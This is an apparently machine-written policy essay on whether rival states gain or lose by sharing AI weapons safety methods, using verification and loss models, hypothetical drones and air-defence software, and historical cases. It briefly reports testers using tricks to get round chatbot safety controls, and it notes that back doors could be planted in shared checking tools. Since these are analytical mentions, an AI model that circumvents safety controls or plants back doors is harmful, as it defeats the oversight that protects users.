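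Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, monitoring deters secret cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the total value that the deal saves for the two sides, *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, then τ must be at least 44 per cent. Suppose inspections that detect more than 30 per cent of attempts would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of inspection meets both requirements, so the two states can't make a deal.

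Coe and Vaynman use the model to explain why Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Iraq feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

The trade-off is worse when what inspectors need to see is stored with other secrets. At a missile base, guards can sometimes keep inspectors out of the building next door, but in recognition software, the same learned numbers determine which airliners the system spares and which bombers it misses. An inspector who could submit any radar track and see the resulting label would soon have a list of ways to fool the system. CNAS suggests that rivals find military strength harder to judge when it lies in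 software, so the owner also has more to hide than it would with tanks or ships.

A narrower test would reveal less. The neighbour could supply recordings of real airliner flights, and the owner's system could return only "fire" or "hold". If it held its fire every time, the neighbour would learn that airliners are safe but very little about how to disguise a bomber. A failure would expose a flaw, so the owner would want to run similar tests in private and repair the software first. Showing that the batteries in the field use the version that passed would be harder. That may require visits to military bases, and the owner could still change the settings afterwards.

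The owner gains little by secretly fielding software that shoots down airliners, so cheating is less tempting than the model assumes. In the formula, *G* is small, and if λ*G* is less than *k*, the owner doesn't benefit from cheating even without monitoring. The owner may still skip tests to save time or money, so the neighbour has reason to want some checks, but they can be much looser than those needed to prevent a hidden nuclear programme.

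### Help that may be a trap

The owner has good reason to distrust a warning from the neighbour. An honest neighbour would say that the system confuses airliners with bombers and ask the owner to hold fire along the coast, but so would a neighbour about to send bombers there. The neighbour could also send a true warning to see which batteries the owner shuts down for repair.

A repair is riskier still, because it could contain hidden sabotage. The usual example is the Farewell case. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, thousands of documents about Soviet efforts to obtain Western technology. France shared them with the United States, and the CIA arranged for doctored goods to reach Soviet buyers. Gus Weiss, a White House official involved in the operation, later wrote that these included computer chips and turbines.

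Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, went further in 2004, writing that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Nobody has produced firm evidence for this, and a KGB veteran from the region remembered only a smaller explosion, which he blamed on poor construction. The case also doesn't involve an open offer of help, because the Soviet Union was acquiring the technology covertly. But even if the story is false, officers who have heard it will hesitate to install an enemy's software.

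The owner can check a warning for itself. Its engineers can replay recordings of aircraft that passed close together and see whether the labels swap. If the labels do swap, the owner can write its own repair without having to trust the neighbour. Checking takes time, however, so the neighbour should send the warning while relations are calm. During a crisis, the owner may have only hours to decide whether the warning is meant to help or is the first step of an attack.

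### Can a warning leave out the flaw?

The neighbour would most like the owner to avoid shooting down airliners but keep missing bombers. It can try to achieve this by choosing how much to tell the owner about the flaw.

| What the neighbour discloses | What the owner can do | What the neighbour gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners on the coastal route are in danger | Have a person confirm each shot there | A hint that a flaw exists |
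| Labels go wrong when aircraft pass close together | Test such cases and look for the cause | The condition its bombers would exploit |
| Recordings that show the swap | Confirm the flaw quickly and repair it | The flaw, and details of how it watches |
| Repaired software | Install it, if it dares | The flaw, and some of its own expertise |

Having a person check every aircraft that a rival's system proposes to shoot down can remove many of the dangerous errors and leave the militarily useful ones in place. If the system labels an airliner as a bomber, the operator can compare it with the flight schedule. But the operator never sees a bomber labelled "friendly", because the system doesn't propose to shoot at it.

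Experience with ordinary software suggests that such restraint is hard to maintain. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI's warning that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". In October 2026 PHP's users received 18 hours' notice of a repair so that they could prepare. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, somebody then accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and others used AI to work out how to exploit it before the repair was due. A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. The researcher in The Decoder's report compared the old and new code of a popular web framework and, with a language model's help, built a working attack in 30 minutes.

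PHP's code is public, so a hint helped anyone who wanted to attack. In the airliner case, the owner has the code, and a hint mainly helps it repair the flaw. Its engineers will want to know why the neighbour is worried about the coastal route, and they can replay every recent flight there, so they may well find the swapped labels. A vague warning improves the neighbour's chance of keeping its advantage but can't guarantee it, so the neighbour should send one only if it is prepared to lose that advantage.

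## When does helping a rival with safety leave the helper better off?

A state that warns its rival about one flaw helps it repair one weapon, but if the state shares its methods for finding flaws, the rival can use them on every weapon it owns or later builds. The drone on the disputed border might then be less likely to attack a road crew, but its owner might also trust it enough to buy 50 more. The neighbour that shared its methods would be safer in peacetime but could be worse off in a war.

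### Why a state might help

In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, Imbrie and Kania worry that militaries will rush untested AI systems into service to get ahead of one another. They think cooperation on safety could reduce accidents and miscalculations. An article from CSET gives the hypothetical example of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia was planning to field by 2027, straying into another state's territorial waters. A coastal state would be safer if Poseidon navigated well, unless Russia ordered it to attack one of that state's harbours.

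Imbrie and Kania acknowledge that cooperation on safety could also let rivals field reliable AI weapons sooner and use them better. Whether helping leaves the helper better off depends a good deal on how much each military cares about reliability when it decides what to field, a question they leave to later research.

The case for help is easier to make for civilian AI. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites American government research on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When testers used standard tricks to get round safety controls, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. DeepSeek has released newer models, so the gap may have changed. But someone could use an unsafe model from either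 country to design a pathogen or attack a hospital network anywhere.

A non-state actor who misuses a Chinese chatbot can endanger both the American and Chinese governments, so making the chatbot safer protects Americans without giving China a better weapon. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, calls this kind of misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Helping a rival with the safety of an attack drone is different, because the rival may later use the drone against the helper.

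A country can help a rival with safety without trusting it. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China or slowing its own work. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Under this approach, which treats binding agreements as a bonus, each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and shares some of what it learns with the other.

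This partly answers an objection from NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute. The institute expects the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China obeys agreed rules, and says that China gains by speeding up while everyone else slows down. That is a serious objection to a mutual promise of restraint, but it has less force against sharing a good way to stop drones from attacking buses, because the drones' owner has its own reasons to use the method and the neighbour doesn't have to slow down.

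Stokes and Remler (2026) make a case for talks on military AI in particular. If the talks work, the risk of a superpower war falls, and if China walks out, Washington still looks responsible. But this is an argument for talking, and while a government can stop talks at any time, it can't take back an engineering method it has shared.

A government may also be able to make its rival more careful without teaching it anything. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their rule might cut corners on safety. If the United States convinced them that it had no such aim, they would have more room to take precautions. Convincing them is difficult because many American officials also want to stay ahead in military AI, and China can see their efforts to do so.

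### Better brakes and faster driving

In RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the first argument against technical help is that safety research has other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a system to give answers that people rate highly, and those people can reward either respect for freedom or loyalty to the Communist Party. Similarly, a method that makes a weapon's software follow instructions more faithfully helps whoever gives the instructions.

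Other methods need some adaptation. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help someone train it to carry them out. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. Such designs are useful to Chinese companies that American export controls have left short of advanced chips.

RAND's main analogy is a driver who may go faster after getting better brakes and a seat belt. Likewise, China would probably put AI in more weapons if the AI were easier to control. Those weapons might make China a stronger opponent, or they might be a little safer but still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

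RAND considers the reply that Chinese researchers will soon make most of the same discoveries anyway, and answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The reply has another weakness, which is that later independent discovery makes a bad transfer less harmful but not good. If the owner would find a method two years later without help, sharing it now brings forward both the accident prevention and the extra weapons it encourages.

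American officials had the same worry about Pakistan. If it had locks for its nuclear weapons, they feared, greater control over launches would encourage it to keep the weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. Accounts of what happened with Moscow differ. RAND writes that the United States shared lock technology. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that it shared basic designs in the early 1960s. CSET writes only that it offered to share the locks.

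The fear about Pakistan was reasonable, but it was a prediction. Suppose a lock halves the yearly chance that a ready weapon is launched without authority. Pakistan would then have to more than double its number of ready weapons before an unauthorized launch became more likely overall. But higher readiness could be dangerous in other ways. In a crisis, Indian commanders might see weapons ready to fire and feel they had to strike first. A lock would not calm them, and they may not know it is there.

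The Soviet Union already had thousands of deployed warheads, so locks on them were unlikely to change how many it kept ready. RAND also points out that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made cooperation easier, while the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with Pakistan and China.

### A simple model of the helper's loss

Some arithmetic makes the brake argument more precise. Let *L* be the loss that the neighbour expects each year from the owner's weapons:

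*L* = *D*(*ah* + *pew*).

Suppose the owner deploys 100 weapons (*D*). Each weapon has an accident rate of 0.02 a year (*a*), and each accident does 5 units of harm (*h*). The chance of war in a year is 0.05 (*p*), the chance that a weapon works in war is 0.5 (*e*), and each weapon that works does 10 units of harm (*w*). The neighbour then expects to lose 10 units a year to accidents and 25 to war, or 35 in all. The table shows what happens if the neighbour offers help that halves the accident rate.

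| What follows from the help | Loss if the chance of war is 5% a year | Loss if it is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No help given | 35 | 15 |
| Accidents halve and nothing else changes | 30 | 10 |
| Accidents halve and the owner deploys 150 weapons | 45 | 15 |
| Accidents halve and effectiveness rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 35 | 11 |

With a 5 per cent chance of war, the neighbour gains from helping only if the owner deploys fewer than about 117 weapons. Even help that prevented every accident would leave the neighbour worse off if the owner then deployed more than 140. With a 1 per cent chance of war, accidents account for two thirds of the original loss, and the neighbour gains from helping if the owner deploys fewer than 150 weapons.

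An accident may also start a war, and the neighbour can allow for this by raising *h*. If *h* is 20 instead of 5 and the chance of war from other causes is 5 per cent, the loss is 65 without help and 45 with it. The owner would have to deploy about 144 weapons to cancel the gain. Help therefore looks best between rivals that do not want to fight but could end up at war by accident.

Sheehan thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made an AI model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If "safer" means fewer accidents and "more capable" means more effective in war, the neighbour's modelled loss falls from 35 to 33. Sharing the technique would reduce that loss as long as the chance of war stayed below 25 per cent a year, so Sheehan's rule of thumb seems sound for most rivals in peacetime.

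But his rule leaves out *D*. With a 5 per cent chance of war, the gain of 2 disappears if the owner deploys 6 per cent more weapons. A technique can pass easily on its technical merits and still leave the helper no better off, because the owner's generals like it and deploy more weapons.

All these numbers are invented. The model ignores, among other things, that the neighbour might respond to the extra drones by buying more of its own, or that the new drones might replace older, more dangerous weapons. The model also takes the number of weapons as given, although the owner chooses it.

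#### How much does safety affect the number of weapons?

Militaries don't always wait for a weapon to be safe, as the rushed testing of the V-22 Osprey showed. If the drone's owner is in the same hurry, it will deploy 100 drones with or without the neighbour's help, so the help will mostly prevent accidents. But if its generals have refused to buy more drones until the software stops attacking lorries, the same help removes their reason for refusing.

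A military that doesn't care about accidents is also a poor candidate, because it may not bother to use what the neighbour sends. The best candidate would deploy its drones with or without help, but would gladly install a safety device that cost it little. A general who keeps grounding the fleet after accidents probably cares a great deal about reliability, so the neighbour should expect its help to put more drones in the air.

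### What published models add

Several political scientists have tried to derive a rival's reaction from its aims and position. Their models differ in what the helper can do and in what makes the rival hold back.

#### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that when a country builds nuclear weapons despite export bans, the bans can make an unsafe arsenal more likely. The United States can keep condemning the programme in the hope that the country gives it up, attack the programme, or accept the weapons and help make them safe.

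In their models, the right choice depends on whether the United States is a "purist" or a "pragmatist" about the spread of nuclear weapons. It also depends on the other country's size, friendliness, tolerance of risk and stage of nuclear weapons development, from not yet having a weapon to having deployed its full arsenal.

That last factor fits the loss model well. Before a country has deployed anything, help with safety might persuade it to start, so *D* could rise from zero. Once it has deployed everything it intends to, *D* has less room to rise and help will mostly reduce accidents. Higher readiness could still undo this benefit, as American officials feared in Pakistan.

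Feaver and Niou also study a small enemy such as North Korea. It tries to steer the United States towards never attacking, while the United States tries to steer it towards never deploying nuclear weapons. If North Korea expected help with a finished arsenal, it would have one less reason to stop building one. The country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, ten years after the article appeared. The argument for making its arsenal safer is stronger now, but other governments would notice if North Korea were rewarded for defiance.

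#### When a rival that is behind takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between a leader and a laggard, either of which may use a technology before it knows how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is both capable and highly hostile may use it while still behind.

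A much simpler example suggests what this could mean for sharing safety methods. Suppose that the laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning a contest without the risky technology and a 30 per cent chance with it. Winning is worth 1 to the laggard, and losing costs it *k*, which is larger the more it hates to see the leader win. The technology also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs the laggard 10. The laggard gains by using the technology if

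0.2(1 + *k*) > 0.05 × 10,

so *k* must be greater than 1.5. A laggard with *k* = 1 holds back, and a more hostile one with *k* = 2 goes ahead.

Suppose the leader shares a method that cuts the chance of disaster to 2 per cent. The right-hand side falls to 0.2, and any laggard that minds losing will use the technology. The help reduces the danger posed by the hostile laggard from 5 to 2 per cent, but it raises the danger posed by the milder one from zero to 2 per cent and triples that laggard's chance of winning. In this example the leader should help only the more hostile rival, which was going to take the risk anyway, though few governments would find that easy to defend in public.

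#### What each side learns about the other

Cooperation on safety also gives each side some idea of how advanced the other is. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) models a race in which states trade safety against performance, and a disaster would hurt all of them. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance. American scientists, for example, raced to build the first atomic bomb for fear of a German programme that turned out to be far behind.

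States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, which reduces the danger, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. On balance, the race is less dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless even a small lead makes victory very likely.

Sheehan wants the United States and China to learn about each other's safety practices. He expects leaders who know nothing about how the other side tests its systems to assume that the other side is racing recklessly. The neighbour could describe how it tests its drones without saying how many tanks they find. That might correct the fear without revealing that the race is close, although an engineer who talks too freely could easily give away that number too.

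#### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. The bargain has to be self-enforcing, meaning each side must do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

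When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. This is probably because a laggard close behind would rather try to overtake, while a leader far ahead has little need to trade help for restraint. In the loss model, this kind of help lowers *D* instead of raising it. The neighbour might offer testing methods for surveillance drones if the owner agreed not to arm any drone that chooses its own targets. The neighbour would then need some way to check that the owner was complying, and inspecting software can reveal a great deal about how to defeat it.

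Sheehan opposes bargaining in the American dialogue with China. He thinks the United States should walk away if China offers more effort on safety in exchange for access to chips, because half-hearted safety work does not solve hard problems. His view is compatible with support for other bargains, because a government can trade for restraint that it can observe, such as a rival leaving a type of weapon unbuilt, but can hardly trade for careful engineering.

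In these models, whether helping a rival with safety leaves the helper better off can depend on hostility, timing and the size of the gap, so a policy that worked with the Soviet Union in the 1960s may be wrong for Pakistan or China. A government can't use any of these models to estimate how many weapons its help would add.

### What to share first

Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation on civilian AI safety by four risks. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, give the rival more of an advantage than the helper, reveal other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a back door. They find shared protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

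The order is somewhat different for weapons, because secrecy matters more and the rival may use the results in battle. The table gives a tentative ranking for the neighbour and the drone's owner, starting with what is safest for the neighbour to share.

| What the neighbour could share | How it could prevent harm | How it could help the owner fight |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and common definitions | Fewer malfunctions look like attacks | Hardly at all |
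| Rules for approving and grounding weapons | More faults come to light before use | The owner may field weapons with more confidence |
| Timers, locks and other external limits | Weapons stop when their orders run out | The owner may keep more of them ready |
| Ways to verify claims about software | Each side can check some promises | Work on them may expose secrets |
| Advice on organising tests | Testers find more dangerous mistakes | They also find weaknesses an enemy could use |
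| Test data and tools | The same, but faster | Engineers can train better weapons with them |
| Methods that make recognition more robust | Fewer attacks on the wrong objects | Decoys and camouflage work less well |

#### Notices, rules and external limits

Incident reporting comes first because a short notice reveals no technical details. If the drone strays across the border, its owner can tell the neighbour that it has lost control without explaining why. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent, and such a notice addresses that danger. The sender takes the larger risk, because if it fully explained how snow confused the drone's camera, the neighbour would learn how to confuse it again.

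The two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and who receives which details. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition so that each country can understand the other's reports. China has useful experience with incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while Americans were still debating how to do it. Those rules show what officials can realistically collect, although they were not written for weapons.

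Two governments could also share rules for managing risk. They could compare the warning signs that make them ground a fleet, or agree on capabilities that require special caution. Bucknall and colleagues consider such protocols fairly safe to discuss because they can record what both sides already know. They worry about the politics, since states and companies often push for international standards that suit their own products. RAND adds that even management advice can act like better brakes, which let a driver go faster.

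Gene editing offers some hope that a rival will adopt safer practices without being given new technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Knight and Singer recount that after international criticism, China punished him and tightened its rules, which now resemble Western ones, at least on paper. But China gave up no military advantage by tightening them, and a rule that kept useful drones on the ground would meet more resistance.

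On safeguards, Knight and Singer would discuss content filters, limits on use and other tools that control a model from outside, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. In the case of the border drone, the neighbour could share the design of a timer or a coded lock and keep its recognition software to itself. The early nuclear locks suited this approach because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, they were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

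#### Verification and testing

Verification ranks lower for weapons than Bucknall and colleagues rank it for civilian AI, mainly because an inspector at a military site might see secrets. They cite a partial remedy from the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Two rivals could similarly agree beforehand on the few facts a software check would reveal.

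A jointly built checking tool might also contain a back door that let one side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. This would suit a general method for proving which version of a program a machine is running, but not a tool that needs the drone's own code.

These proposals differ most over advice on testing. RAND thinks the United States would be safer avoiding technical matters altogether. Knight and Singer would share how to organise red teams but not the specific techniques that work. Sheehan would go furthest and discuss ways to test for dangerous capabilities, moving to more general approaches if the details proved too risky.

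A method for testing a system can also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues recall that language models did much better on many tasks when testers told them to "think step by step". The instruction helped testers find out what a model could do at its best, and developers then put it into products. Similarly, pictures of hidden tanks that a drone mistakes for lorries would help the drone's engineers teach it the difference. The neighbour can advise the owner to test in snow and rain without handing over the pictures.

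#### Robustness methods

Methods that make recognition more robust come last because they can both reduce accidents and defeat the neighbour's decoys. The neighbour has less control over these methods than the ranking suggests. It can withhold its own unpublished work, but scientists publish much of this research, and a rival's engineers can read it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. They add that a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks in 2015, which greatly advanced the field.

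The neighbour could still help with the part of the problem that worries it most by giving the owner thousands of labelled aerial pictures of its own buses, ambulances and road crews, taken in every season. The owner could photograph many of them anyway, and the pictures would not show how the neighbour hides its tanks. Better recognition of buses would let the drone spare more of them. A ruthless owner could use some of the improvement to get extra hits by setting the drone to fire on weaker evidence, but the neighbour would not have provided any training data for recognising decoys.
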